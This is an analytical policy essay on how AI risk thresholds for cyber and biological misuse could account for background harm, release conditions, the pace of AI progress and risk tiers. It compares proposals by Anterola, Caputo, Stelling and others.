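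The floor is also meant to avoid depending on one lucky run. A model would cross it only if the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate was above zero. However, with the method that Anterola and colleagues specify, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.3 percent. One success is therefore enough to cross the floor, so a model's chance of crossing depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 40 percent chance of crossing in 10 attempts and a 92 percent chance in 50. Anterola and colleagues would fix the number of attempts in advance but don't propose one.

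This floor does not depend on background risk, despite the common measure of harm. Anterola and colleagues say it would stand even if their damage figures changed. In their illustrative model, most of the added harm would remain even if the AI never completed the simulated attack. A regulator working back from a $1 billion limit would have to set the trigger at a much weaker ability, such as writing convincing scam messages in bulk. The floor marks an important change in what models can do, but a model just below it could still cause a lot of damage.

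By December 2026, the best models were breaking into a much harder test network in every completed run, so the floor no longer distinguishes one frontier model from another. Anterola and colleagues had anticipated this and proposed higher levels for models that find software flaws by themselves and for models that break into well-defended targets unaided. They would test the two abilities separately because each improves at a different speed. According to one outside analysis, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws, but its advantage in finding them was less clear.

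Biology has no floor that anyone could apply today, but Anterola and colleagues describe what one might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage of an attack, with a range for each estimate. A computer would repeatedly draw values from those ranges and calculate the whole attack's chance of success. A model would cross the floor if the 90th percentile of the results was more than, say, double the chance without AI, which would mean that a one-in-ten chance of a doubling is enough. The improvement would also have to come from the stages that now stop most attackers, such as obtaining materials, because models already help so much with planning that further gains there may change little.

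Nobody has published the expert estimates that this calculation needs. RAND compared attack plans written with and without AI, but it scored each plan as a whole. Anthropic's trials cover more of an attack, but outsiders can't repeat them. In cyber, the simulated network stands in for the estimates, but biology has no equivalent test. Such a test would have to cover a whole attack, remain hard for the best models and be trusted by more than one organisation. The leading virology test covers only part of the problem, and models already score about 52 percent, compared with 22 percent for experts.

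Even if the biology floor worked, it would not account for background risk, because it uses a ratio. Anterola and colleagues give no biology figures for the number of attempts or the deaths per attack. Two regulators could agree that a model doubled the chance of success and still disagree 200-fold about how many deaths it would add. The floor is also designed for mass-casualty attacks, so a model that helped with an attack killing a few hundred people might not cross it, even though that death toll would far exceed the 50 in California's law.

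### Adjusting for how a model is released

The proposal's release conditions take more account of harm. Anterola and colleagues multiply a model's added harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access through the company's servers. The factor is 2 for downloadable weights, because people can copy them, retrain them and remove their safeguards. When access is limited to vetted users, the factor ranges from 0.001 for low-skilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers.

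The table applies these factors to a model with Mythos Preview's abilities, using the central estimate of cybercrime damage and both ends of its interval.

| Release condition | Exposure factor | Added harm if background is $100 billion | If it is $500 billion | If it is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
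| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The model treats AI's extra attacks as a share of existing ones, so the tenfold uncertainty about the background produces a tenfold uncertainty about added harm. The size of the background would not matter if somebody could count the extra attacks directly, but nobody can do that before a release. The uncertainty therefore also affects how good the safeguards must be. To keep added harm below $1 billion a year, they would have to cut exposure to 7.4 percent of the public level if the background is $100 billion, to 1.5 percent if it is $500 billion, and to 0.7 percent if it is $1 trillion. A company whose safeguards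 cut exposure to 5 percent would pass under the first estimate and fail under the other two.

This uncertainty doesn't change some of the decisions. In every column, the added harm from public access exceeds the $1 billion limit, and the added harm from internal use stays far below it. Access for vetted users also stays below the limit, but the margin shrinks as the background grows. With the lowest background, the true exposure would have to be about 16 times the assumed figure for added harm to reach $1 billion, but with the highest, only 1.6 times.

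That margin matters because the exposure factors are guesses, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. To replace them, auditors would have to measure how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often users get around the filters, and how easily someone could steal an account or the model itself. Companies have set few targets for judging the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks and found none with a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to evade them.

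### Measuring the pace of progress

Automated AI research needs a different kind of rule because it doesn't lead to one particular harm. An AI that speeds up AI research could bring forward dangerous abilities in every domain, leaving defenders less time to respond, and there is no past record for estimating the damage. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a threshold for speed, which a company would cross if its models improved at least five times faster than the past trend over at least three months.

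They derived this from the companies' own rules. OpenAI's threshold refers to a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months. Anthropic's refers to twice the usual rate of progress, which it describes as two years' progress in one. If "several months" means three, OpenAI's threshold amounts to 1.25 years' progress in a quarter of a year, so both thresholds amount to one extra year of progress.

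To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. If C is a model's score and t its release date, the rate of improvement between an earlier and a later model from the same company is

r = (C₂ − C₁) ÷ (t₂ − t₁)

On Anthropic's own version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161. That is a gain of about 44 points a year, 2.7 times the company's earlier trend of about 16 points a year. It did not cross the threshold, which would have required Mythos Preview to score about 175.

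The trend has to come from a fixed period, such as 2024. If it included recent models, each acceleration would raise the trend, and progress could keep speeding up without crossing the threshold. The rule also detects an acceleration only after a company has built the faster-improving models, and it can't show whether the acceleration came from AI or from the company buying more computing power. Anterola and colleagues reply that unusually fast progress is a reason for caution whatever its cause.

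A single general score can hide a jump in one dangerous ability. In a simple average of 20 tests, a 40-point gain on a hacking test would raise the overall score by only two points. Steady improvement would never trigger a threshold based on speed, even if models acquired one dangerous ability after another. The score also doesn't reflect who can use the model or how much harm people already do in each domain. Any scheme for pacing AI development as a whole would have the same gaps if it relied on one general score. A government could use such a score to see that defenders in every domain were running out of time, but not to identify which domain was in most danger.

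### Tiers of expected harm

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo that followed a meeting of experts at Oxford, proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by the harm they can be expected to cause. A company would choose the safeguards for each tier in advance. For example, an 85 percent chance of minor harm and a 1 percent chance of serious harm might both fall in an acceptable tier, while a 95 percent chance of minor harm and a 5 percent chance of serious harm might both fall in an unacceptable one. The company would classify each system repeatedly, from before training until after release, and government institutes would supply information that companies lack about likely attackers.

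Where analysts have enough data to estimate likelihood and severity, they would define tiers in numbers. Caputo and colleagues think cyber is suitable because its background risk can be measured, and because AI will probably cause small incidents there that analysts could learn from before it causes large ones. That expectation seems reasonable for ransom attacks but less so for worms, where one of the first incidents could be among the worst.

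Where risk can't be quantified, Caputo and colleagues would define tiers by scenarios. The highest tier would mean that a whole scenario had happened, and lower tiers would mean that parts of it had. They give damage to the information environment as an example of a harm that is hard to quantify, so much of persuasion would probably belong here. In biology, a company would have to count early signs, such as novices succeeding in laboratory trials, as part of the scenario, because waiting until part of an attack had happened would be far too late. They would use tiers based on capabilities only as a last resort.

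This approach makes good use of the evidence each domain has, but it makes the domains harder to compare. If "dangerous" meant an expected dollar loss in cyber and a partly completed scenario in persuasion, a government couldn't tell whether the two labels stood for similar amounts of harm. An unchanged system could also move to a different tier, for instance because crime had increased. That is useful for protecting the public but makes it harder for a company to plan.

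### Networks of probabilities

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes estimating risk with Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked events with a probability for each link. Its main example is phishing. In a simplified, invented version, criminals send an employee either a clumsy message or a convincing one.

| | Clumsy message | Convincing message |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting past the email filter | 5% | 20% |
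| Chance of fooling the employee after that | 10% | 30% |
| Chance of doing both | 0.5% | 6% |

If 10 percent of messages are convincing before criminals have a good AI model, then

(0.1 × 6%) + (0.9 × 0.5%) = 1.05%

of all messages succeed. If the model raises the share of convincing messages to 80 percent, the success rate rises to 4.9 percent. Now suppose that the company improves its filter so that only 5 percent of convincing messages get through. The success rate falls to 1.3 percent, close to where it began, although the AI model is as capable as before. A threshold based on the model's writing ability would not register the better filter.

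The network can also work backwards from a result to its likely cause. With the original filter, convincing messages make up 57 percent of successful messages before AI and 98 percent after. This could help a security team decide whether to train employees to spot clumsy messages or look for other protections.

Analysts can combine different kinds of evidence in one estimate. For example, they might treat an expert's guess that 20 percent of convincing messages get past the filter as if it came from 50 observed messages, of which 10 got through. If a trial then sent 150 more and 60 got through, the new estimate would be 70 out of 200, or 35 percent. Background risk enters the estimate through the starting probabilities. As crime changes, analysts can revise the background risk in the same way.

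No standard method yet exists for turning a model's test score into one of these probabilities, and a threshold would depend most on that step. Analysts also have to keep the network up to date, and some of the data come from security firms that may overstate a threat because they sell protection against it. The white paper criticises companies for treating thresholds as strict yes-or-no lines, but a company that has estimated the risk at 4.9 percent still needs a limit to decide whether to release the model, and the network cannot supply that limit.

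### One tolerance or several

With any of these methods, a regulator could either tolerate the same amount of added harm in every domain and let the capability triggers differ, or choose a separate tolerance for each domain.

Koessler and colleagues see a shared level as a way to spend safety resources consistently. If companies spent heavily to prevent a few deaths in one domain while neglecting a cheap precaution that would prevent many in another, moving some of the money would save lives, but people might not notice this without a common measure.

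American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits for explosive debris, toxic releases and blast waves, each about 30 in a million, and later replaced them with a single combined limit of 100 in a million. The total stayed about the same, but an operator with very little toxic risk could now accept more risk from debris. A combined limit for AI would similarly let a company with strong biology safeguards accept more cyber risk. This is efficient if the risk estimates are sound, but if they are wrong, a company could increase the risk in one domain to offset a reduction in another that never happened.

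SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, takes a position between the two. Its researchers Stelling and colleagues expect a company to state its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, for each domain, perhaps in dollars for cyber and deaths for biology. A company also gets credit if it applies one tolerance to every domain. Most of the twelve frameworks describe some kind of tolerance, usually in words and often vaguely, but none states a tolerance with numbers for both severity and probability.

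Most reasons to treat domains differently are compatible with a common tolerance. Powerful cyber models help defenders as well as attackers, so a regulator could subtract the harm they prevent from the harm they cause. A pandemic may be worse than many small losses with the same total, so a regulator could give extra weight to large disasters in every domain. Neither adjustment requires allowing more harm in cyber just because cyber already has more. Persuasion would need its own limit, probably on conduct, because the harm itself is disputed.

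### The case for fixed, uniform thresholds

Accounting for background risk is much more complicated than using a fixed capability threshold, which is the same for everyone and doesn't require an estimate of background harm. That simplicity is useful because two laboratories that run the same test on the same model under the same conditions should get similar results, without needing secret intelligence about criminals. By contrast, the cyber model by Anterola and colleagues uses 30 inputs just to describe the background, and anyone checking a company's estimate might have to dispute each one.

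Fixed thresholds also give a company less room to choose convenient assumptions. A company that wanted to release a model could take $100 billion as the background for cybercrime, cite a published interval, and cut its estimate of added harm to a fifth of the central figure without saying anything false. It couldn't do this if the threshold depended on whether the model completed an attack in a test.

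A common threshold is also harder to weaken through competition, because a company's obligations don't loosen when a rival is careless. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry.

Perhaps most importantly, a fixed threshold works even when nobody knows how much harm to expect. A smoke alarm goes off at the same density of smoke in every building, whether or not the building has had a fire before. This causes some false alarms, but nobody has to estimate the chance of a fire before installing one. In biology, estimates of background risk differ 200-fold, and waiting for a reliable one could mean waiting until after an attack.

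One reply is that fixed thresholds also rely on an estimate of background risk but leave it unstated, since anyone who calls a doubling dangerous has already assumed something about the background. Making the assumption public lets others challenge it. Ziosi and colleagues add that safeguards are harder to justify and calibrate when the threshold has no direct link to a specific path to harm.

Existing thresholds also lack many of the advantages their defenders claim. Words such as "meaningful" and "significant" leave room for convenient assumptions, and when a threshold is defined by uplift, a company can choose a baseline that suits it. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve companies at 10 percent or less on expressing their thresholds in numbers. OpenAI's 2023 framework suggested a numerical test for cyber, a more than twofold gain in productivity on key tasks, but a later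 version dropped it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* could not establish why.

Much of the argument for uniform thresholds supports holding all companies to the same standard within each domain. A shared minimum standard for cyber risk would help prevent a race to the bottom between companies, even if the standard for biology were much stricter or looser. The argument doesn't require the same degree of uplift to trigger safeguards in both domains.

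A regulator could similarly address the problem of convenient assumptions by publishing one estimate of background harm for each domain, requiring every company to use it, and keeping it fixed for a set period. Companies could then no longer pick a favourable figure, and outsiders would have only one estimate to dispute. The estimate would go out of date, though, and quickly in cyber, where attacks have changed within months. The regulator could revise it on a schedule, and sooner after a sudden change, as long as no company could ask for a revision just to get a model released.

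The smoke-alarm argument is stronger in biology, where a precautionary test of ability makes more sense than a precise limit on harm. It is weaker in cyber because even an estimate with a tenfold range is precise enough to show that a twofold threshold would trigger far too late.

Common thresholds of either kind would still need someone to enforce them. California's law can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for falling short of a shared industry standard. Anterola and colleagues conclude that outsiders could already check parts of their cyber floor, but that no existing body has the power to audit a company's safeguards against that floor and impose a penalty.
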